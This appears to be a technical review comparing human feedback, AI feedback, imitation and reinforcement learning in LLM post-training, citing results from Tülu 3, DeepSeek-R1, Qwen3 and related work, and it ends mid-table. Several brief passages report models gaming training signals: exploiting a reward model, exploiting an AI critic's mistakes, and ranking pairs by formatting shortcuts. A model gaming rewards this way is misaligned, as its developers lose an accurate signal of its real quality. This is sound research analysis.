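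The sharpest contrast in favour of people comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of open reward models. Its developers compared ways of filtering a pool of public preference pairs with labels of doubtful quality. Filtering by language models improved the average reward-model score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Filtering by people improved it by 2.3 points over the starting data. Giving the language models similar examples that people had already checked raised the score by 0.9 points compared with filtering without those examples.

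This experiment started from the same pool in both cases, but people and language models kept different pairs, so the final training data differed. The developers also suggest that their AI judges may not have been good enough. The result shows that careful human checking can improve a messy public collection a lot, but a better AI critic might narrow the gap.

Both *Skywork-Reward-V2* and *Hybrid Preferences* rely heavily on reward-model tests, which are an imperfect guide to how good a student will be. In Google's trial, reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those trained on AI labels on every task (79.3% against 74.2% on summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% on helpfulness and 72.1% against 69.7% on harmlessness). Yet the students trained with the human-label reward models only tied on the first two tasks and lost on the third. Lee and colleagues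 also found that a simpler labelling prompt gave a more accurate reward model but a worse student.

Lee and colleagues also trained one reward model on both human and AI labels for summaries. The resulting student beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not significant. Pooling the labels did not help, but choosing which pairs people should label seems to. The two approaches were tested differently, though, since Miranda and colleagues mainly measured reward models, while Lee and colleagues had people judge a finished student.

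### Human-written demonstrations

Training on human feedback has often improved on SFT, which seems to conflict with the finding that SFT on GPT-4's answers works as well as learning from GPT-4's feedback. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from using human-written answers for SFT, since people find it easier to pick a good answer than to write one. Annotators may prefer longer and more detailed answers than they write, which leaves room for preference training to improve on SFT.

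If this is right, preference training should make a student better than the people it first imitated. Results from Google's summary task fit this prediction, since people preferred the human-feedback student's summaries to the Reddit users' own 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that figure and the human-feedback student's 73% win rate over the SFT student imply that the SFT student would beat the Reddit users about 60% of the time. Imitation alone may have made the student slightly better than the original writers, perhaps by averaging out their lapses, but preference training added a much larger improvement.

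Reddit users wrote their summaries casually and without pay, so their work is easy to improve on. OpenAI chose its writers more carefully for InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the company graded applicants on answers they wrote to sensitive prompts and checked how well their preferences agreed with the researchers'. The people it hired both wrote demonstrations and compared outputs. Human feedback still improved on SFT, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on careless writers or on having a different group of people do the judging.

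Some of the advantage over SFT comes from people preferring longer answers, as Sharma and colleagues suspected. In Google's trial, the win rate of human feedback over SFT on summaries fell from 73% to 61% after adjusting for length, and in AlpacaFarm, PPO more than doubled the length of the average answer. A developer could ask demonstrators for longer answers without any preference training.

The argument also holds only if people are reasonably good judges. In AlpacaFarm, one crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time, about as often as the simulated evaluators did. Training can average out a lot of random disagreement, but not shared mistakes. Judging is easier than writing when the main difficulty is effort or writing skill, but much less so when it is knowledge. Annotators who don't know a subject well enough to write a good answer may also fail to notice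 that a confident answer is wrong. For example, someone who doesn't know why bread goes stale in the fridge could well prefer a fluent but wrong answer about dryness.

The fact that people judge better than they write also doesn't mean that the critic has to be a person. In Google's trial, the student trained with PaLM 2 L's feedback beat the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time, practically the same as with human feedback. When demonstrations are weak, any competent critic can help. People's better judging is therefore a reason to prefer preference training to imitating people, but it has little bearing on whether human or AI feedback is better.

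AlpacaFarm complicates the argument in a different way, because a language model wrote its SFT answers. Human labels still raised the student's win rate against that model, text-davinci-003, from 44% to 55%. So human feedback can also take a student past an AI teacher, at least a fairly weak one, though longer answers contributed some of the gain. Further SFT on the answers people preferred produced a win rate of only 38%, which suggests that the student needed to learn from the contrast with the rejected answers.

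A stronger AI teacher would be a harder test for human feedback. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 won 70% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, even though the researchers asked it to keep its answers short. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a student that imitated GPT-4 would need to beat GPT-4 only about 35% of the time to match the 55% win rate achieved with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues did not train such a student, so it is unknown whether LLaMA 7B could have imitated GPT-4 that well.

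For developers today, the relevant alternative to human feedback is usually imitating a strong model. Because this doesn't rely on human-written demonstrations, their weakness is no longer much reason to expect imitation to perform worse than human feedback.

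## Experiments that remove the stronger model

If a student still improves when nothing better than itself writes or judges the answers, copying a stronger model can't fully explain the gains from preference training. Geng, Ivison and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a student can learn from the difference between two answers even when the better one is no better than its own. SFT on the better answers should then have no effect or cause harm, while preference training on the pairs should teach the student to produce answers better than either.

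### Tülu 3 without its strong models

Their main experiment kept the student and prompts of the 8B Tülu 3 recipe but replaced the preference pairs that GPT-4o had judged. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred answer in the new pairs, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. The researchers counted the larger model's answer as better without having a critic compare the two. They also tried two other pairs of small models. All scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

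| Preference data | Preferred model's own score | Student's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | many models | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak pairs worked as well as training on the original data, whose GPT-4o labels alone cost about $10,000. The weak pairs' 0.4-point lead means little, since Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds for that setup. The Tülu 3 developers had also picked their best run.

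Qwen 2.5 3B's average score is almost the same as the student's, but it was better than the student on seven of the 11 tests. On MATH it scored 63.1 to the student's 31.2. A very poor result on DROP, a reading test, pulls its average down. About 85% of the student's total improvement came on the seven tests where Qwen was better, so the experiment did not really remove the stronger model for some skills, especially maths.

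Copying Qwen can't explain all of the student's improvement. On AlpacaEval 2, the student scored 36.1, about twice Qwen's 17.8. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the student rose from 71.3 to 78.6, although Qwen scored only 64.0.

The pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models are a cleaner test. The 1.5B model beat the student only on MATH, yet the student gained a little over one point on average across the other ten tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the student's score rose from 76.0 to 79.8 by learning to prefer the answers of a model that scores 66.2. The average gain is much smaller than the headline six points, but it is harder to attribute to a stronger model.

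Training on the weak Qwen 3B pairs also lowered the student's average on six safety tests from 93.2 to 85.5, slightly below the 87.3 it reached with the original data. Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so the preferred answers probably trained the student to be less resistant.

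### What the controls rule out

In a pilot experiment, Geng and colleagues removed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B from UltraFeedback, which left only answers from models that users rated below the students. SFT on the preferred answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers paired with worse ones raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. A 3B student started at 57.8 and showed the same pattern, falling to 54.0 with SFT and rising to 59.0 with DPO. The pilot still used GPT-4's scores to determine which answers were better, so the training data still depended on a stronger model's judgment.

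A second experiment used no model stronger than the student in any role. Llama 3.1 8B and a 3B model from the same family answered the same 50,000 prompts, and DPO trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers instead lowered the score to 62.7, and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is too small to be strong evidence by itself, but the drop with reversed pairs suggests that the direction of the preference mattered.

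The effect is far larger for a feature that is easy to count. When asked for answers with bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. After SFT on answers with three sections, it wrote 4.4. After DPO that preferred three sections to two, it wrote 81, and in one case it put almost every word in bold. DPO that preferred two sections to three reduced the count to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers left it at 6.1. So the student can go well beyond anything in its training data, but the pairs show only the direction of the change, not how far it should go.

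Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the best weak pairs to test whether a strong critic would have helped. GPT-4o agreed in 80.5% of cases with the rule that the larger model wins. Training on its labels gave a benchmark average of 62.9, against 63.4 with the rule, so GPT-4o's judgement brought no measurable benefit on these pairs.

To test how much the gap in quality between the answers matters, they trained the student on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o score the models' answers from 1 to 5. The student's gains increased with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. But two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the student worse than it started. In both cases, DPO made the preferred and the rejected answers less likely. The researchers suspect that the student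 was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

They also trained the student by SFT on each Qwen model's answers. SFT helped only when the Qwen model was stronger than the student, and stronger models helped more. But DPO with the 3B model's answers as the preferred ones beat SFT on the 72B model's answers. In contrast, Sharma and colleagues found that training on GPT-4's answers was at least as good as learning from its preferences.

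### Why a difference can point towards the truth

Geng and colleagues prove that learning from two weak sources can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Here a prompt is a random point $x$ with $d$ coordinates, and a response is a yes or a no. The right response is yes if $x$ lies on the positive side of the plane perpendicular to a vector $\theta^*$. Each model is also a vector, and its error rate is its angle from $\theta^*$ divided by 180°. For example, a student that is right 80% of the time is 36° from $\theta^*$, and two response sources that are right 70% and 60% of the time are 54° and 72° away.

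The student trains to prefer the better source's response $y_c$ to the worse source's response $y_r$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

For a single point, the update is proportional to $(y_c-y_r)\,x$. This is zero wherever the sources agree, so the student learns only from their disagreements. Averaged over all points, the update follows the direction

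$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Each source has a part that lies along $\theta^*$ and a part at right angles to it, which is its error. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a model and $\theta^*$. The part of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first source is more accurate, however inaccurate both are. Errors that the two sources share cancel in the subtraction, but the rest remain in $v$ and may move the student in a wrong direction.

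The student's first steps improve it if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle > 0$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the student's own cosine and $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the error parts of the student and of $v$. The first term is the useful signal. The second causes harm when the leftover errors line up with mistakes that the student already makes. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so this term is usually small. For sources that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible pairs improve the 80% student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

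The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If all the errors are exactly at right angles, the student in this example peaks at 80.2% accuracy. If training continues indefinitely, its accuracy ends up at 57%, below both sources. The loss has no counterpart to DPO's reference model to hold the student back, so the researchers rely on stopping early. If the two sources' errors point in the same direction, most of the error cancels, and the student can reach about 87%. Two models from the same family may well share many of their mistakes, which could partly explain why pairing them works, but this is a guess about language models based on a much simpler model.

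### The student's earlier teachers

Tülu 3's 8B student had already been through SFT on answers from people and from GPT-4o, and the Llama students in the pilot were finished commercial models. Removing strong models from the preference stage doesn't remove what the student learned from them earlier. Geng and colleagues concede in a footnote that this earlier training may have reduced the benefit of further SFT. Their result that weak pairs beat imitation of a 72B model is therefore less impressive than it seems, since the student may already have learned most of what it could from imitation.

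The objection is much weaker against the gain from DPO. The student had learned from the same strong teachers before both scores were measured, so their help can't explain the difference. A stronger model could still explain the gain where Qwen 2.5 3B itself was stronger than the student. The earlier teaching may also have been necessary for the gain. GPT-4o's answers could have given the student abilities that it used unreliably after SFT, and training on the weak pairs could have made it use them more often.

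To find out, researchers would need to take a student that had learned only from people or weak models and train it on the same weak pairs. The one replication on a different student doesn't meet this condition, because it used the SFT version of OLMo 2 7B, whose developers follow much the same approach as Tülu 3's. The model's average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the weak Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with OLMo 2's own preference data.

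The small models may also have learned from a stronger model. According to *Olmo 3*, the Qwen 3 models, which are one generation newer than those in the main experiment, learned through distillation from the largest model in their family.

### What later work found

The Olmo 3 developers also used the method for their reasoning models, but their preferred answers, from Qwen3-32B, were not weak. They used a single pair of models partly because few open reasoning models were available for a varied pool. For the 32B student, DPO raised 14 of the 17 scores reported in *Olmo 3*, and the average across all 17 rose by about two points. Scores rose from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 66.2 to 70.7 on the 2025 AIME maths competition. The IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

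Qwen3-32B scores 90.2 on LiveCodeBench, so some of the coding gain could well come from distillation. On PopQA, a test of obscure facts, the student's score rose from 33.1 to 37.0, although Qwen3-32B scores only 30.7. These results support the idea that the student learns from contrast, but the training recipe still includes a strong model.

*Decomposing the Delta*, by Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), came closer to removing the stronger model. (This is a different Lee from the one behind Google's trial.) The student, a reasoning model called Nemotron-8B, was trained on either of two sets of preference pairs. In one set, unchecked solutions from a 7B model, s1-7B, were preferred to those from its 3B sibling. In the other, correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, were preferred to its incorrect ones. DPO improved the student's maths by a similar amount with either set. SFT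 on the preferred solutions helped when DeepSeek-R1 had written them and hurt when s1-7B had. In this experiment, the student needed a strong model's solutions for imitation but not for preference training.

A stronger model still helped outside maths. When the researchers kept the 3B model's solutions as the rejected ones but took the preferred ones from increasingly strong models, maths scores hardly moved, while science and coding scores rose steadily.

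Another result from Lee and colleagues complicates the whole approach. They built pairs from a single model's solutions and found that training the student to prefer wrong solutions to right ones still improved its maths. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Another possible explanation is that DPO on maths solutions helps somewhat whichever solution is marked as preferred. That can't be true everywhere, because reversing the pairs in the Llama experiment removed the gain.

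*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious challenge. In the original preference data for the 1B OLMo 2 model, many models wrote the answers and an AI critic ranked them. Curci and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from a single pair of models, one larger and one smaller. The original data raised the student's average score on four tests by 4.80 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other students, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with single-pair data than with the original data.

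They trace the failure to shortcuts. Suppose an answer either has some surface feature, such as bold headings, or lacks it. If the preferred model uses the feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, someone who looks at nothing else can pick out the preferred answer with accuracy

$$\text{Acc} = \frac12 + \frac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the same two models write every pair, and the one whose answers are always preferred uses headings in 90% of them, while the other uses headings in 30%. Picking the answer with headings, and guessing when both or neither have them, is then right 80% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help. With a varied pool, the model that uses more headings sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so headings predict less. Gemma 2 27B's answers were longer than Gemma 2 9B's in 87% of cases. For one pair of models, a simple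 classifier that saw only the formatting of maths answers could tell the two apart perfectly. The students became very good at ranking the training pairs without getting better at the tests.

Length may partly explain why single pairs worked for Tülu 3's student but failed here. In the successful Qwen 2.5 pairs, the preferred answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the student couldn't succeed just by writing more. But the OLMo 2 pairs that Curci and colleagues tried had little length bias and failed too. The strength of the models may matter more. For a 1B student, learning to prefer Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 2 9B looks a lot like the 72B-over-32B pairing that hurt Tülu 3's student. Curci and colleagues didn't test the Qwen 2.5 pairs, so their results limit how far the method generalises but don't overturn the original finding.

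They also drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark score instead of using a critic. The resulting data worked better than single pairs for three of four students, but much less well than the data with an AI critic. A strong critic may therefore have mattered for these students, although GPT-4o's labels made no difference to Tülu 3's.

### A very small critic against human labels

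All of these experiments compare preference training with imitation or with other preference data. Tao and Li's *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* is relevant to the comparison between AI and human critics. In Google's trial, a critic the size of the student had already worked nearly as well as a larger one. Tao and Li used OPT-125M, a critic with 125 million parameters, for students 10 to 100 times its size.

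The experiment used 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The critic trained on the human labels for half of them, then labelled the other half. Each student had two versions, one trained on the critic's labels and the other on the human labels for the same pairs. Both versions went through SFT on the preferred answers, followed by DPO. A separate, large reward model scored them, and higher scores are better.

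| Student | Labels from OPT-125M | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |

The small critic also outperformed human labels for three 7B students from other families and on summaries of Reddit posts. The two were about even when GPT-4 was the evaluator. That test used only 100 prompts per student, which gives a standard error of up to five points, so it is safer to conclude that the critic is about as good as human labels than that it is better.

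Stronger critics made little difference. OPT-1.3B scored 4.78 with a critic of its own size and 4.91 with Llama 3 8B, and both critics were trained on the same human labels. It scored 4.52 with GPT-4, but GPT-4 had only written instructions to work from, so this result is weak evidence of how well it can judge.

OPT-125M's labels are partly indirect human feedback, because the critic learned from about 50,000 human choices. It was also useful with far fewer. With human labels on a sixteenth of the data, the student scored 4.31 using the critic's labels and 4.37 using human ones.

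The critic's labels matched human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li trained one student only on the pairs where the two disagreed, so every label contradicted the human one. That student scored 4.01, compared with about 2.2 before any training and 4.84 with all of the critic's labels, so it kept more than two-thirds of the full gain. Human labels in this dataset are unreliable, and the evaluator agreed with the critic in 44% of the disagreements. But a good part of the gain must come from the text of the answers. The students began as plain pretrained models, and SFT on either answer in a pair would teach them to behave like an assistant. Anthropic's assistants, very probably stronger than OPT-1.3B, had written those answers. The experiment therefore removes the strong critic, but students trained on human labels and students trained on AI labels both still learn from a stronger model's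 answers.

### Fitting this together with the case for imitation

The students in Sharma and colleagues' experiments had learned from GPT-3.5 at most before they imitated GPT-4, so they had a lot left to learn from it. Tülu 3's student had already learned from GPT-4o. It is therefore unsurprising that imitation did well in the first case and poorly in the second, and the two findings don't conflict.

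The experiment in which GPT-4 was both teacher and critic is harder to reconcile with the weak-pair results. GPT-4's feedback added little or nothing to students that GPT-4 had taught, yet pairs from two small Qwen models added six points to a student that also had strong teachers. The choice of tests explains less than one might expect, because Tülu 3's student also gained most in chat, rising from 12.2 to 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2. That student's starting point probably explains more, since GPT-4o had written only some of its SFT answers, while Sharma and colleagues' students had learned only from GPT-4's answers to the kind of prompt used in the test. Geng and colleagues also tuned DPO much more carefully, trying several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and dataset sizes.

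The labels on the Qwen pairs carry no information, because the larger model always wins, yet DPO still worked. This makes it less convincing to blame the weak result with GPT-4 on how little information its one-sided labels carried. The source of the rejected answers may matter more. When the student writes them and a strong model writes the preferred ones, DPO comes close to imitating the strong model, as Pan and colleagues showed for a related setup, and GPT-4's students had already imitated GPT-4. When a third, weaker model writes the rejected answers, the student can also learn from how they fall short. Training GPT-4's students on pairs from two small models would test this, but neither team did so.

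## Imitation and reinforcement learning in reasoning models

The students in the 2024 experiment answered immediately, and for them SFT on GPT-4's responses matched AI-feedback training. Newer models reason before they answer, often for thousands of words, so a student can learn more from imitation by copying the teacher's reasoning as well as its conclusions. Reinforcement learning also no longer needs a critic when a maths problem has a known answer or a programming task comes with tests, because a simple program can reward the student for getting it right.

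Rewards from an answer checker aren't AI feedback, because they don't depend on a model's judgment. If researchers compare reinforcement learning on these rewards with imitation, only the imitation side learns from a stronger model. The confound then favors imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and imitation may win because its teacher is strong, even if it is no better as a method.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

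DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran the best-known comparison on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two training runs that started from the same pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B. In one, the student trained with reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the student wrote over five million attempts. The other run used only SFT, making two or three passes through about 800,000 answers produced with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters.

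| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 (maths) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on R1's answers | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Imitation scored higher on every test, by a wide margin on the harder ones. But R1's skill came largely from reinforcement learning. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, had no SFT, and rewards for correct answers raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9. The 32B student was therefore copying what reinforcement learning had achieved on a much larger model. This is good evidence that a small student should copy such a model if one is available, but it gives little reason to think reinforcement learning is dispensable. DeepSeek's researchers similarly call distillation economical and effective, but think further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement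 learning.

The compute needed to train a student also depends on whether the teacher already exists. Making R1 from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 took 147,000 GPU-hours, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. A developer who trains a student on R1's published outputs doesn't have to repeat that training.

Imitation also left the 32B student short of what a model of its size can achieve. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored 79.5 on the same AIME test in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers left out a reinforcement-learning stage after SFT, although they expected it to help substantially.

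A student can also learn from a stronger model before either kind of training, because its pretraining text may contain other models' reasoning. To rule this out, DeepSeek's researchers repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version, a gain that copying an earlier reasoning model can't explain.

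### On-policy distillation

During SFT on a teacher's reasoning, the student model always continues text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, and this mismatch becomes a bigger problem as answers get longer. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) gives the mismatch as the reason for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. According to *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 models all use this method.

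The student first writes a complete attempt at a problem. The teacher then reads the attempt, and at each position it gives the probability with which it would have written the student's next token, $x_t$, after the same preceding text. Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, defines the training signal for that token as

$$d_t = \log\frac{p_T(x_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_\theta(x_t\mid c_t)}$$

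where $c_t$ is the problem together with everything the student has written so far, $p_T$ is the teacher's probability and $\pi_\theta$ the student's. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the signal is about 0.6. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the signal is about −2.3, a strong push away from it.

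The signal's average over the student's own choices at a given position is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,p_T)$, which is never positive and reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The goal is therefore imitation, as in SFT, but the student writes all the text, as in many forms of preference training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the method as reinforcement learning with a reward for every token. The teacher acts as a kind of critic, but it can only favour what it would have written itself, whereas GPT-4 choosing between two answers can prefer one that it would never have written.

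The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares this method with reinforcement learning on an 8B student that had already been through SFT on answers from larger Qwen3 models. The student was then trained further with one of the two methods, on maths and programming only. The figures in brackets are the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
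|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on larger models' answers | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| then reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| then on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better on every test, using a tenth of the computing time. Again, only the distilled student had a stronger model to learn from, and the 1,800 hours don't include the time spent training that model. The Qwen team also argue that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, because it raised the bracketed figures while reinforcement learning left them unchanged. This is very weak evidence, since each year's AIME has 30 problems and the rise amounts to one extra problem per year.

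The row for reinforcement learning is more surprising given the 2024 experiment, in which GPT-4's feedback added little or nothing to students that GPT-4 had taught. This student had also learned from much stronger models, but rewards for correct answers raised its AIME 2024 score by 12.6 points. Sagtani and Garg, by contrast, found that an answer checker added almost nothing after good demonstrations. The bracketed figures may explain why the results differ. Before the second stage, Qwen's student could solve 90% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once but got only 55% right on average, so rewards could make it more reliable. In Sagtani and Garg's experiment, most of the remaining errors were the same in every attempt, so there were few correct answers to reward on those problems.

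### Matching the compute

A fairer comparison would give both methods the same budget and include the teacher in that budget. Ma comes closest to this. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote programs for 172 contest problems, and a grader ran each program and scored it from 0 to 100.

| Training | Training tokens | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | – | 7.10 |
| SFT on answers from Qwen3.8 Flash | 103.5 million | 6.88 |
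| Reinforcement learning, 15 updates | 41.7 million | 10.17 |
| Reinforcement learning, 124 updates | 747 million | 14.65 |
| On-policy distillation from the 124-update model | 35.3 million | 14.03 |

At similar budgets, distillation beat reinforcement learning by almost four points. But the teacher was a copy of the student already trained with the full 747 million tokens of reinforcement learning. When the teacher's training is included, distillation requires slightly more training than the full reinforcement learning run alone and scores slightly lower. It saves training only if a suitable teacher already exists or can teach several students.

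The student clearly gained more from reinforcement learning than from imitating a much stronger model through SFT. Flash scored 34.99 on these problems, nearly five times the student's score, yet copying its answers did not raise the student's mean score. Reinforcement learning raised it by three points with less than half as many tokens. But the SFT student earned some credit on 86 problems instead of 70, and reinforcement learning uses more than ten times as much GPU time per token. The full reinforcement-learning run also did not rely on checkable rewards alone, because an AI judge helped rank the programs in 69 of the 124 updates.

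### Which teacher is stronger?

Ma also tried Flash and another strong model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 30.42, as teachers for on-policy distillation. With these teachers, the student's score fell from 7.10 to between 3.07 and 3.71, and its typical reasoning shrank from about 57,000 tokens to fewer than 4,000. The student's own RL-trained copy scored only 14.65, but as the teacher it raised the student's score to 13.55 on average over three runs. Ma then predicted the same pattern for maths before testing it, and the prediction held. A 1.5B student rose from 47.4% to 55.2% with its own RL-trained descendant as the teacher, but only to 48.2% with a stronger 32B teacher.

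In both domains, the better teacher gave the student's original reasoning a higher average probability. Both successful teachers were later versions of their students, so it is unknown whether this measure would identify a good teacher from an unrelated model family. The maths teacher had also been trained on the problems used for distillation.

In contrast to these failures, strong teachers worked very well in Qwen3, probably because the Qwen3 student had first copied its teachers through SFT. When Ma gave the student a round of SFT on Flash's answers before on-policy distillation, Flash raised the average score by 0.84 points instead of lowering it, although other training settings changed too.

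The same problem occurs with ordinary SFT on chat. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, 2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 prompts and trained five small student models on each set of answers. They scored the students on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two chat tests with AI evaluators. The best teachers overall were Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B taught almost every student better than Gemma 2 27B did, and Llama 3.1 70B was a better teacher than the 405B version.

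The best teacher also depended on the student. Students from the Qwen and Gemma families did relatively well with teachers from their own family. The Gemma 2 2B student did best with answers from its own instruction-tuned version, the smallest Gemma teacher in the set. This resembles Ma's finding that a student's best teacher can be a model trained from that student.

Xu and colleagues also compared seven teachers, including GPT-4, for a 4B Llama student on a second set of prompts. Each score below is the mean of the two chat tests.

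| Teacher | Student's score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.6 |
| GPT-4 | 5.7 |

GPT-4, the strong teacher in the 2024 experiment, came last. Xu and colleagues suspect that its answers were shorter and that the evaluators preferred longer ones. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also came last on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2.

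Xu and colleagues think the teacher's compatibility with the student is what matters, much as a good university textbook may be no use to a primary school pupil. They measure compatibility by the student's average loss on the teacher's answers before training, which is high when the student assigns the text low probability. Combining this loss with a reward model's rating of the answers predicted the best teachers more accurately than almost all the other measures they tried. Ma instead measures how improbable the student's text is under the teacher model.

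Equal benchmark scores don't make two teachers equally good. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), two teachers had average accuracies of 58.98 and 58.92, but the one trained to give shorter answers produced a weaker student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a teacher needs a way of reasoning compatible with the student's and something new to offer. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), teachers with extra post-training helped even on training problems they couldn't solve, while teachers built by the same recipe as the student didn't help even on problems they could solve.

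Extra reinforcement learning does not reliably make a model a good teacher. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the RL-trained teacher scored highest but was the least effective. The paper's explanation is that a useful teacher must give higher probability to the student's correct attempts than to its incorrect ones.

In the stronger-teacher confound, "stronger" therefore has to mean "produces a better student". The benefit of a better teacher in the laboratory example, $W_C - W_A$, does not include the teacher's own score. A laboratory that picks the top model on a leaderboard for run C may get a poor teacher, which would make imitation look worse than it is and preference training look better than it is.

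### Critics that learn from a stronger critic

This lesson about teachers should carry over to comparisons with AI feedback, because it concerns only the imitation side. The gains from reinforcement learning after imitation may not carry over. An answer checker can reward a correct solution that no available model would have found, and its verdict doesn't depend on how persuasively the student writes. An AI critic makes mistakes that a student can learn to exploit. DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero on checkable rewards for 10,400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that in the last stage of R1's training, they used preference rewards in only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead the model to exploit the reward model. None of these comparisons includes a matched arm with human labels, so they don't bear on the choice between human and AI critics.

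Essays, advice and most everyday requests have no checkable answer, so reinforcement learning on them needs a judge to score the responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied what makes such a judge effective. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold standard and had it score answers in Tülu 3's preference data on a scale of 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict these scores and then served as judges in training three student models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. gpt-oss-120b then evaluated the students on new prompts.

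Some of the critics reasoned before giving a score. Liu and colleagues normally trained these critics first with SFT to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold standard. For comparison, they trained others with reinforcement learning alone. The figures measure each critic's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect agreement.

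| Critic's training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | 89.3 |
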